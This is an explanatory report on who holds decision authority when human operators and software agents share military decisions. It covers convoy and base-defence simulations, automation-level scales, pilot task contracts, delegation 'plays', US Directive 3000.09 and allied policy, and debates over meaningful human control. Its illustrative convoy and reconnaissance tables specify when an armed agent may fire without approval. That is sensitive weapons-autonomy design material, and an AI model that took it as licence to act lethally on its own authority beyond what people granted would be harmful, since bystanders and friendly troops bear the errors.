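# Who Holds Decision Authority in Mixed-Initiative and Adaptive Military Control

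## How people and software share military decisions

In a mixed-initiative military system, a person (the operator) and a software agent share decisions in real time, and either can start an action or take over a task. An agent is software that pursues set objectives, monitors its surroundings and can propose or carry out actions. US military researchers have tried such systems in simulated convoys, in the defence of a coastal base with unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, and with small robots that accompany an infantry squad. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) reviews that work for the US Army Research Laboratory. Anyone who sets up or judges such a system needs to know who holds decision authority, which is the right to settle a decision, as distinct from proposing it or carrying it out.

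*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two simulator experiments in which participants supervised a convoy. The operator rides in a crewed vehicle and supervises it along with an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle. The display holds a map, camera pictures from each vehicle, a window for messages from command and another for messages from an agent named RoboLeader. The map shows the planned route as a solid line. When an icon on that line marks possible trouble ahead, RoboLeader recommends a detour, which appears as a dashed line. The operator has to accept or reject the detour while still scanning the ground on every side for threats. RoboLeader was deliberately made fallible, and *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* gives its reliability as 66%, so an operator who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong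 about one time in three.

Proposing a route, deciding on it, carrying out the decision and changing who does each of these are separate roles in this scene, though people often confuse them. RoboLeader proposes the route, and the operator decides. In a real convoy, the driver of the crewed vehicle and the software that steers the unmanned ones would carry out the decision. Nobody could change this division of labour in the simulation, because the experimenters had fixed it beforehand. In a fielded system, the operator might hand route choice to the agent for the next hour, or the agent might take it over if there were signs that the operator couldn't keep up.

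Decision authority also varies by task within a single convoy. According to Barnes and colleagues, an agent can manage the spacing between vehicles by itself as a housekeeping task, and it must handle collision avoidance by itself because there is too little time to involve the operator. The agent may also detect a suspicious object and leave the operator to judge what it means.

Initiative means starting an action, a proposal or a transfer of a task without being asked. RoboLeader has initiative because it volunteers its detour, but it has no authority over the route. Barnes and colleagues compare the agent to a soldier under a commander, since armies encourage soldiers to show initiative as long as they understand the intent of their orders. For the same reason, the researchers find the word "autonomy" misleading in a military setting. The dictionary defines it as freedom from outside control,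 but every combat system remains subject to ultimate human control. They admit that such control is hard to reconcile with fast-moving situations, in which an operator may have no time to agree to anything.

### Adaptive, adaptable and static control

The terms for types of control mostly concern the last of the four questions, who may change the division during the mission.

Under adaptive control, the system changes which functions are automated. It monitors the surroundings or the operator's state for a trigger, automates functions during overload or an emergency, and returns them to the operator when conditions are normal again. Because the operator gives no order at the moment of the switch, human control depends on what Barnes and colleagues call a contract, which the operator initiates before the mission and which specifies whose decision takes precedence. Under adaptable control,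 also called adjustable autonomy, the operator chooses when to make the change during the mission, for instance by calling a play, a predefined plan that the agent fills in and carries out.

Static automation keeps the same share of the work throughout. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, gives the autopilot as the standard example. The pilot can turn it on or off, but it does not adjust to workload or circumstances. The distinction between static and adaptable control is less sharp than this example suggests, since a pilot who switches off the autopilot also changes how much is automated. In the review, the difference seems to be that an adaptable system lets the operator choose among levels or types of help to suit the situation.

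Vogl and colleagues point out that adaptable control gives one more task to a pilot who may already have too many. Adaptive control removes that task, but the technology must correctly detect when the pilot needs help, using heart, brain or eye measurements or cues such as the phase of flight. Several experiments have compared the two approaches.

A mixed-initiative system can include both adaptive and adaptable control. In the convoy, collision avoidance could take over by itself when another vehicle swerves, which is adaptive. The operator could hand over routing for a quiet stretch of road, which is adaptable. Meanwhile, the operator and the software could keep settling detours together. Barnes and colleagues want emergency protocols that let the agent act to avoid a collision without waiting for permission, and let the operator take authority back to stop an attack on friendly forces.

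Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, use the term differently, sorting systems only by who may change the agents' level of autonomy. Control is adaptive if only the agent can change it, adjustable if only the supervisor can, and mixed-initiative if they do so jointly. The convoy simulation is mixed-initiative under the Army Research Laboratory's definition, because operator and agent share the route decision, but not under Hardin and Goodrich's, because neither could change how control was divided. Outside the military, Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, analysed 86 papers on data-analysis software and also found no consensus on what "mixed-initiative" means. The label is therefore weak evidence of who controls what in a system, and it is safer to ask the four questions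 about each task.

### Levels and stages of automation

The usual way to record how people and software share decisions is a ten-level scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the scale the form that most later work follows.

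| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent offers no help; the operator decides and acts |
| 2 | The agent offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The agent narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The agent suggests one option |
| 5 | The agent carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | The agent allows the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The agent acts, then always informs the operator |
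| 8 | The agent acts, and informs the operator only if asked |
| 9 | The agent acts, and itself determines whether to inform the operator |
| 10 | The agent decides and acts without reference to the operator |

At level 5, management by consent, the agent proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator agrees, whereas at level 6, management by exception, it goes ahead unless the operator refuses. An operator who doesn't respond because they are distracted, overloaded or out of radio contact therefore stops the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. Missile defence can work by exception, with the operator able to override the system until a critical time limit, after which it fires automatically.

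Different parts of the ladder measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the agent presents. The step from 5 to 6 changes whether the agent acts when the operator doesn't respond, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. RoboLeader's detour would be at level 4 if the operator then had to redirect the vehicles by hand, and at level 5 if pressing "accept" redirected them, though the operator has the same authority over the route in both cases.

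A system rarely has the same level of automation for all its work, so Parasuraman and colleagues divided the work into four stages that can each have their own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the convoy, cameras and sensors gather most of the information automatically, and the agent does much of the analysis when it assesses a threat. The decision to take the detour still requires human consent. Action is highly automated for the unmanned vehicles and manual for the crewed one. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers judge such a combination of levels first by its effects on the people involved, including their workload, awareness and loss of skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Barnes and colleagues draw on this work for a rule of thumb that filtering information is a good candidate for automation,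 while choosing an action with serious consequences usually needs human oversight.

### The objection to levels

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object that function allocation, adaptive automation, adjustable autonomy and mixed-initiative interaction all treat design largely as dividing up tasks and control. They consider the central issue to be interdependence, meaning what each party needs from the other to do its part.

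In the convoy example, the operator needs to know why the agent prefers a detour in order to judge it, and the agent may need the news that has just arrived in the operator's other message window in order to propose a good one. One agent might display only a recommendation, while another gives its reasons and lets the operator correct a mistaken assumption. Both work by consent at level 5, so a buyer could not tell from the level alone that they are very different to work with.

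In 2018, a human-factors journal devoted a special issue to the dispute over levels of automation, which *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) summarises. Mary Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. Neelam Naikar argued that levels describe who does what, but that a designer also needs to know who *can* do what if circumstances change. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended levels as one useful variable in a broader model that also covers the interface and how people interact with the automation.

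The defence is strongest on authority. An account of interdependence can show that the operator needs the agent's reasons and that the agent needs the latest report from command. It does not by itself determine what the vehicles do when operator and agent disagree, or when the operator fails to answer. In a military system somebody has to decide that in advance, and a level specifies it for a given task at a given moment. But the critics are right that the final say is worth little to an operator who lacks the information or the time to use it, so a specification needs both kinds of description. Some later methods try to combine them. Van Tuijn et al. describe design patterns that set out the roles in a team and then how information, tasks and authority pass between people and automation as a situation unfolds.

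### Workload, situation awareness and trust

Workload is the demand that tasks make on an operator's limited attention and time. Agents are usually added to reduce it, but they do not always do so. The FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, warns in its design guidance that automation can distract people from their main task and increase their workload. RoboLeader works out detours for the operator, but it also adds messages to read and a recommendation to check. Too little workload is also a problem. Vogl and colleagues cite evidence that boredom and monotony cause stress and poorer performance. Researchers measure workload with questionnaires, physiological measures such as eye tracking, or performance on a secondary task. Wright and colleagues used a standard NASA questionnaire and eye tracking, while Hardin and Goodrich measured how long items waited for the operator to classify them.

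Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. In the convoy, the operator must notice the icon, realise that it marks a threat on the planned route, and foresee when the vehicles will reach it. An operator can notice the icon but fail at the other two steps. Such failures become more likely when an agent does the work for long periods, because the operator has fewer reasons to follow events. The operator may then have to take over without knowing the current situation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation as a remedy, on the idea that people who keep part of the task stay better informed about the rest. Vogl and colleagues particularly emphasise the handoff, the transfer of a task between operator and agent. They want clear signals of when and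 why control is passing.

Trust links how reliable an agent is to how much an operator relies on it. The aim is for reliance to match reliability, so more trust is not always better. Barnes and colleagues distinguish misuse, which is relying too much on unreliable automation, from disuse, which is failing to rely on automation that works. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, leads to misuse. If an agent recommends the right route two times in three, an operator who always accepts or always rejects its recommendations is no longer judging the routes. Trust can mean an attitude, which researchers measure by questionnaire, or a behaviour, which they measure by counting misuse and disuse. Attitude and behaviour do not always change together. In one base-defence experiment that Barnes and colleagues review, information about the agent's uncertainty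 improved operators' decisions without a significant rise in their trust ratings.

### From dynamic task allocation to current agents

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed dividing work according to what people do better and what machines do better. The division is static if designers make it once, at the design stage. Work on dynamic task allocation in the 1970s moved this choice to the time of operation, so that a task could go to whichever party was free or better placed. The agents of that period mostly followed rules. Monadjemi and colleagues recount that these agents read their sensors and took pre-programmed actions while a person at a control board supervised them.

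In 1989 Victor Riley proposed describing a machine along two dimensions: its relevant knowledge and its authority to act. In 1999 Eric Horvitz published principles for mixed-initiative software on office computers. The US defence research agency DARPA funded a large programme on mixed-initiative control of robotic forces in the early 2000s, and the RoboLeader experiments began around 2010.

Poor language understanding limited these military systems. Barnes and colleagues report that, in tests, commercial speech software understood 70 to 80% of commands to a small robot when the software's vocabulary held little beyond those commands, but about 5% when the vocabulary was much larger. Agents built on large language models now take instructions in ordinary language and return finished analyses. In Riley's terms, these agents have far more knowledge than the earlier systems, but their jurisdiction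 is set separately. A unit that replaces a rule-based route planner with a language-model agent still has to decide whether the agent may do more than propose routes.

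## Deciding which decisions a person must keep

Whoever sets up a mixed-initiative system has to list the mission's decisions and mark which may move to the agent, under what conditions, and which must stay with a person. "Defend the convoy" is too broad for this list because it contains at least seven decisions: to detect an object, track it, identify it, rank it against other threats, choose a response, engage, and abort.

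### A decision table for a convoy

Suppose the convoy's unmanned ground vehicle carries a gun and the main threat is small explosive drones. A drone that comes into view 2 kilometres away, flying at 20 metres per second, arrives in 100 seconds. If the gun can hit it only within the last 600 metres, the operator and agent have 70 seconds to work out what it is and what to do, then 30 seconds to shoot. These are round numbers for illustration, and a real unit would substitute its own.

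| Decision | Reversible? | Time available | Harm from an error | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Yes; the operator can dismiss a false alarm | Continuous | A missed drone, or false alarms that use up the operator's attention | Agent |
| Track | Yes, if the agent finds the object again | Continuous | Later orders apply to the wrong object | Agent |
| Identify | Yes, until someone acts on it | Most of the first 70 seconds | A friendly or civilian aircraft counts as hostile, or an attacker as harmless | Agent proposes, operator settles |
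| Rank threats | Yes; the order can change at any moment | A few of the 70 seconds | The gun points at the wrong drone first | Agent; operator can reorder |
| Choose a response | Partly; the convoy can rejoin its route but not recover lost time | The rest of the 70 seconds | Jamming that cuts friendly radio links, or a shot where a turn was enough | Operator, from the agent's options |
| Engage | No | 30 seconds | Dead bystanders or friendly troops; if nobody shoots, a lost vehicle | Operator; may move to the agent for incoming drones |
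| Abort | Partly; the gun can resume if the drone is still in range | Seconds | A needless abort exposes the convoy; a missed one can kill | Either; only the operator can order the gun to resume |

Whether a decision in the upper rows can be reversed depends on what happens next. The operator can correct a mistaken identification with little harm until somebody fires because of it. If the gun automatically fires at anything the agent labels hostile, the agent in practice decides to engage, even if the table gives that decision to the operator.

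Ranking is a clerical task for a single drone, but when twenty objects are in the air and the display holds five, it determines which fifteen the operator never considers. The agent can keep this decision provided the operator can open the full list and change the order.

The conditions on engagement are stricter. In this example, the agent may fire on its own authority only if the target is an unmanned aircraft closing on the convoy, no friendly aircraft are flying in the area, and the operator can still stop the shot. If any of these conditions fails, authority returns to the operator. A drone that first appears over a treeline 500 metres away leaves 25 seconds for all seven decisions, so a unit that expects such attacks has to settle beforehand whether the gun may work by exception, as missile defence can.

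The operator and the agent both need the right to abort. The agent may detect a friendly aircraft before the operator does, and the operator may have heard information on the radio that the agent doesn't have.

Decisions about a person at the roadside need a separate table. Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, points out in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. The convoy can often stop short or go round, so the operator may have minutes instead of seconds to decide, and the worst error is to kill a child. The operator therefore keeps the identification, response and engagement decisions under all conditions.

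Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work where there is little clutter, such as at high altitude or on the open ocean. He argues that in close ground combat soldiers have to infer intent from context and behaviour, and that more data or computing power will not give software that ability. That last claim is hard to establish, and a designer does not need it to use his distinction between surroundings. A convoy can meet a drone over open desert and a figure in a village window within the same hour, and a single setting for the whole vehicle would be wrong in one case or the other. Authority should therefore depend on the target and the place.

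### What the Pentagon's directive requires

In the United States, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers only armed platforms, so it applies to the ground vehicle with the gun but not to an unarmed scouting aircraft. Designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

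The directive's classification of a weapon depends largely on who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The agent may still find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot, so a semi-autonomous weapon can do everything the table assigns to the agent in its first four rows. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, which the directive terms "operator-supervised". Roughly, a weapon that works by consent is semi-autonomous and one that works by exception is autonomous.

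The classification determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they select only materiel targets (broadly, equipment and not people) and defend either crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks or deployed unmanned vehicles. An operator-supervised gun that shoots down drones can therefore be exempt, though it still needs the ordinary approvals for a new weapon.

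A weapon that normally works by consent but switches to management by exception when the operator is overloaded has an autonomous mode, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, even if it spends only one minute a day in that mode. A unit also may not widen the target settings in the field, for example from drones to the people who launch them. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region, must get specific approval before they use or modify a weapon beyond the exempt purposes.

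Operators must also have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon's functions. The interface must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, as well as the system's status. A single master switch would be a poor way to comply, because an operator who wants the gun to stop firing still needs the agent to track drones.

The directive has no separate rule for a lost radio link. It mentions degraded communications and jamming only in its definition of failure, alongside human error and software faults, and requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. Another requirement partly covers a lost link. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended must stop or get further input from the operator, and without a link it can only stop.

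But this does not forbid a weapon from operating within those limits after the link fails. A semi-autonomous weapon could then engage only targets that the operator had already selected, while an autonomous one could keep selecting its own. The convoy's table therefore needs an entry for lost communications. A gun that always ceases fire when the link fails protects bystanders, but it also lets an attacker disable the convoy's defence by jamming the link.

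### What the directive leaves open

"Appropriate levels" has no agreed definition. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The directive also does not require a "human in the loop", although people often assume that it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, had already corrected that mistake.

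The limits of a "specific target group" are also unclear. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at such a formation 20 minutes after aircraft spot it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the swarm breaks the law of war in doing so.

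The same thing could happen to the convoy on a smaller scale. Suppose the operator approves fire on six drones, which then split up, and two more objects arrive from another direction. A designer can deal with this without waiting for the Pentagon by attaching the approval to the six tracked objects and letting it lapse for any the agent loses track of.

Another problem is that the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, even though an agent that only ranks threats or proposes strikes can strongly influence who dies. Just Security finds it unclear how the directive would classify agents that plan operations for commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would suit the convoy table, where an error in tracking or identification can decide what the gun hits.

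The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Designers outside the government therefore have few precedents for what reviewers accept as appropriate judgment.

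On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, by early September, and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July but may since have been published, so designers should check for it before relying on the 2023 wording. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Management by exception would meet that definition as easily as management by consent. US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire.

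Congress has considered more specific rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. Weapons would have to allow supervision by operators, include ways to intervene or terminate, have fail-safes for manual control, and record the data and logic behind each target selection. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft was not yet law, but most of its requirements, unlike "appropriate levels", are concrete enough for an engineer to test.

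### Allied policy and the US–China talks

British policy is worded differently from American policy. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American standard with the British standard of "appropriate human oversight", the term used in a November 2024 Ministry of Defence publication. Wider British doctrine commits to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility.

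The British wording seems more demanding because "oversight" suggests that somebody watches the weapon while it operates, whereas under the American wording a commander could exercise "judgment" before activating it and then leave it alone. But "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" leave British and American designers with much the same question, since neither formula settles whether the convoy's gun may fire at a drone without approval.

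At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. Their statement does not cover conventional weapons such as the convoy's gun.

### Control of each use of force, or command

The dispute over the standard is older than these statements. A growing number of states and campaign groups want international rules on autonomous weapons or a ban on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Human Rights Watch calls for a treaty that includes both bans and rules. Much of this debate concerns "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition. In its strict form, it means that a person controls each use of force.

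The best reason for the strict form is that a person deciding at the moment of firing can consider facts nobody foresaw when the mission began. Ramos makes this argument about close combat. He would welcome software that combines sensor data and points out contradictions, as long as a person makes the lethal decision.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) objects that the idea assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who micro-manages them. This objection is serious for the convoy, whose operator has 10 seconds to approve each shot if three drones come into range together, and 3 seconds if ten do. At 3 seconds per shot, the approvals take up time and add very little judgment. Witnesses similarly told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans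 can authenticate, critics warn*).

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead. They take the idea from mission command, a philosophy with roots in the Prussian army that most Western armies now profess. The commander states the operation's purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk. Subordinates then make the local decisions, which lets them act quickly when circumstances change. Australian doctrine separates command, which covers responsibility, authority and leadership, from control, the narrower matter of how subordinates carry out orders. On this view, a commander could delegate local execution to an agent and keep command. For the convoy, the commander would specify what the gun must protect, where it may fire and how much danger to bystanders is tolerable, and the agent would handle each drone within those limits.

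But mission command was designed for human subordinates and depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem. A lieutenant whose orders no longer fit the situation can recognise this, depart from them and explain the choice afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues rate several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines, depending on context. An agent built on a language model may interpret a written intent quite well, but nobody can court-martial it for a bad decision. When a commander delegates to a lieutenant, a second person becomes answerable for the decision. Mission command loses that safeguard when the commander delegates to software, while the subordinate also becomes faster.

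In the convoy table, the two standards conflict mainly over engagement. Command is the better standard against incoming drones, because the target is equipment, the agent can check most of the limits itself, and delay may kill the crew. The case for strict control is stronger when the targets are people, since no statement of intent can list all the innocent reasons for someone to crouch beside a road. The exemptions in Directive 3000.09 make nearly the same distinction. International negotiators have also moved towards standards that vary with the situation. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

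### Why the commander remains responsible

A commander who delegates a decision is still responsible for it. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, divides command into three things a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and two things a commander does (making decisions and leading). A commander who lets an agent decide when to fire therefore hands over some of the work but keeps the position that makes them answerable for it.

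US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and their rules of engagement. The department's AI principles add that its personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. These duties fall on people because whoever holds a duty must be able to give reasons for a decision and suffer consequences for a bad one.

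Delegation changes what the commander answers for. If the operator approves each shot, investigators will ask whether that approval was reasonable. If the agent fires on its own authority and hits a friendly aircraft, they will concentrate on earlier choices. They will ask whether the commander knew that friendly aircraft were in the area, whether tests had covered similar conditions, and whether anyone left the agent running after it had already misidentified something. Engineers and testers may share the blame, because the AI principles cover development as well as use.

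Criminal liability is less certain. Under the international law doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is usually liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, so the doctrine fits it badly. Prosecutors would probably have to look at the commander's own decision to use the weapon, which is difficult if the agent did something nobody could have expected, as in Just Security's example of the scattered tanks.

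Ramos describes taking responsibility for a decision made without software. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in on his platoon. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

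The episode is mainly evidence about responsibility. Ramos relied on reports from others and still answered for the order. A commander who relies on an agent's identification is in a similar position, except that snipers can explain afterwards what they saw. To review an agent's identification, investigators need a record. That is a good reason to keep the targeting logs that the Senate committee proposed, even where no law requires them. The episode is weak evidence that people judge targets better than machines do, since a person made the mistake and Ramos thinks software might have helped to prevent it.

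## Writing the division of authority before the mission

A commander who remains responsible for an agent's decisions has good reason to set its limits before the mission, because the operator may be unable to set them later. A fighter pilot who blacks out in a hard turn can't approve a change of control, so from the late 1980s aviation researchers considered a "safety net", software that would fly the aircraft until the pilot recovered. In *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 paper for a NATO symposium, Taylor, Brown and Dickson recall that pilots were guarded about the idea and that overriding their authority "proved hard to sell". The researchers' answer was to have the pilot agree beforehand to the conditions under which software may take over, so that a change of control in combat carries out a decision the pilot has already made.

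### The Cognitive Cockpit's task contracts

The British Ministry of Defence funded the Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year project to build such a system for fast jets. Its contract scheme is called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). The pilot assigns each task one of six levels, most of which are named after army terms for supporting units.

| Level | Name | What the agent does | What the pilot does |
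|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | At Call | Advises if asked | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Advisory | Advises unasked | Accepts or ignores the advice, and acts |
| 3 | In Support | Advises, then acts if authorised | Authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct Support | Acts on its own advice unless stopped | Can revoke the action |
| 5 | Automatic | Acts | Can interrupt |

Level 3 is management by consent and level 4 is management by exception. Before the flight, the pilot accepts the default level for each task or chooses another, and agrees to rules for changing it. In the air, the pilot can change a level by voice, touch screen or the buttons on the throttle and stick. The agent can change a level only under the agreed rules.

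Taylor and colleagues give the example of an aircraft releasing chaff, material used to confuse radar. This task starts at level 5. Under certain conditions, such as when less than 30% of the chaff is left, it may drop to level 4, 2 or 0, but never to 3 or 1. The pilot can look up these conditions during the flight. A rule like this makes sense because waste matters more as the stock runs down, so the pilot should get a chance to cancel a release.

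Three software modules apply the contract. One tracks the aircraft and the threats around it, and another estimates the pilot's state from signals such as gaze, heart rate and brain activity. The third compares this information with the mission plan and adjusts the levels.

In the project's demonstration scenario, a jet leaving its target comes under a missile battery's radar. The encounter lasts a few seconds and involves four of the six levels. Jamming is at level 3, so the agent waits for the pilot's approval. The turn across the radar beam is at level 2, so the pilot flies it on the agent's advice. Chaff starts at level 5 and drops to level 4 when the stock falls below 30%. The agent then announces that it is about to release more, and does so if the pilot does nothing.

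A Royal Air Force test pilot flew the scenario repeatedly for a demonstration at Farnborough in March 2001. This showed that the software could run a contract under pressure. It is weak evidence that ordinary squadron pilots would write good contracts or remember them, because only one pilot flew the scenario and he was a professional tester.

### Calling a play

Setting levels task by task suits one aircraft, but an operator with a dozen vehicles would have far too many tasks to go through. Plays deal with this by grouping tasks under a name. Chris Miller and Raja Parasuraman modelled the approach on how people delegate to each other. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) breaks an act of delegation into a task, the resources for doing it, and some authority over each. An assistant told "Get me to LAX on Monday" has more autonomy than one who must use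 a particular booking site, and has even more if allowed to spend $5,000 without asking instead of $100.

Miller describes a play named "Overfly target". The operator calls it and designates the target, and may add constraints such as a particular drone or an altitude. Planning software then works out how to get a suitable drone into the air, fly it to the target through a series of waypoints, take the pictures and finish the mission. An operator who wants more control can call only "Fly to target", or give the waypoints one at a time.

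The agent can hold any of seven degrees of authority over a task:

- **Full:** it acts and need not report.
- **Inform:** it acts and reports.
- **Override:** it acts unless the supervisor steps in.
- **Approval:** it plans, but waits for consent before acting.
- **Recommend:** it suggests a plan, and the supervisor decides who carries it out.
- **Monitor:** it comments on the supervisor's own plan.
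- **None:** the supervisor has not delegated the task.

The agent's level of authority can vary within a single play. It might need approval to launch a drone, have full authority over the flight, and only recommend which pictures to take. Resources have their own limits, so the agent might use the company's drone freely but need permission to use the battalion's. Some limits can also apply to every play. Miller's example is a standing rule that the agent never has more than Approval authority over releasing a weapon, whichever play the operator calls.

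The separate settings for authority were a proposal when Miller wrote. His existing Playbook software had mostly used a single arrangement, in which the agent planned within the operator's constraints and submitted the plan for approval before or while carrying it out.

The US military's IMPACT project applied plays to base defence. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation in which operators managed a dozen vehicles. The architecture connects an interface for calling plays to agents that allocate vehicles, plan routes and recommend courses of action. If a guard reports movement at the north fence, for example, the operator calls an inspection play, marks the spot, and requests a vehicle that has a thermal camera and can arrive within five minutes. The agent compares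 the available vehicles, chooses one and plans its route. The operator then checks the plan and accepts or changes it. Later experiments with IMPACT examined how well people check such plans.

A play can also call for a vehicle that belongs to someone else. Oldham, Ruff and colleagues (2024) extended a base-defence simulation so that teams could request control of each other's vehicles, and had eleven people with drone or battle-management experience try the new screens. Written authority over resources matters most here, because two operators may each believe they have first claim on the same drone.

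### An agent between the operator and the robots

Even with plays, one person can supervise only a limited number of robots. A common estimate uses the time a robot can safely go unattended and the time each intervention takes. If a robot can run alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can in theory serve seven in rotation. Barnes and colleagues object that combat is too volatile for such a schedule. If three robots get into trouble at the same time, the last one waits 30 seconds for help.

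RoboLeader, the agent from the convoy experiments, was designed for this problem. It is an intermediate supervisor that directs several robots and reports to one operator. It checks the robots' status reports against the plan and combines any changes into a single proposal, such as the convoy's detour. If the operator accepts, RoboLeader sends the orders to the robots. Army researchers have also used versions of it in simulated surveillance and policing missions.

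Barnes and colleagues also describe larger hierarchies, in which one operator oversees several supervising agents. These hierarchies can rearrange themselves if the mission changes or an agent fails. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes DARPA field exercises at US Army urban training sites, in which one commander directed a mixed swarm while researchers measured the commander's workload.

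An intermediate supervisor such as RoboLeader complicates the division of authority because the operator's authority over RoboLeader and RoboLeader's authority over the robots must both be defined. The simplest rule is that RoboLeader can't pass on authority it doesn't have. If it needs approval to leave the planned route, so does every robot under it. A mistake by RoboLeader can also affect all the robots at once, and an operator who sees only its summary is less likely to catch the mistake.

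### An agreement for a reconnaissance mission

*A Design Pattern for Working Agreements in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Gutzwiller, Espinosa and colleagues, 2017) calls a settlement between people and autonomous systems a "working agreement."

Suppose a platoon must find out by 06:00 whether its vehicles can cross a bridge 4 kilometres away. It has two small fixed-wing drones, A and B, and a ground robot, C, all unarmed. The operator calls a bridge-inspection play and flies A by hand for a close look. An agent in RoboLeader's role flies B and drives C. As with the convoy, the numbers are illustrative.

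| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The agent may choose routes, speeds and camera angles for B and C inside a corridor 1 kilometre wide. It may steer any vehicle to prevent a collision. |
| Actions that need approval | Sending C onto the bridge, flying B below 100 metres, or borrowing the company's spare drone. Silence means no. |
| Forbidden actions | Leaving the corridor, flying over the village, or passing locations to a weapon system as targets. The limits on movement apply whoever is in control. |
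| Takeover | The agent takes over A if the operator says "take A", or if the operator has sent A no command for 20 seconds. It takes over at once to prevent a collision. |
| Veto period | After the 20 seconds, the agent sounds a tone and shows a notice. The operator has 10 seconds to refuse. Silence means yes. A spoken order or an imminent collision involves no veto period. |
| Lost communications | After 10 seconds without a link, a drone circles inside the corridor for 3 minutes, then flies back to its launch point. C stops, or backs off the bridge if it is on it. Unused approvals lapse. |
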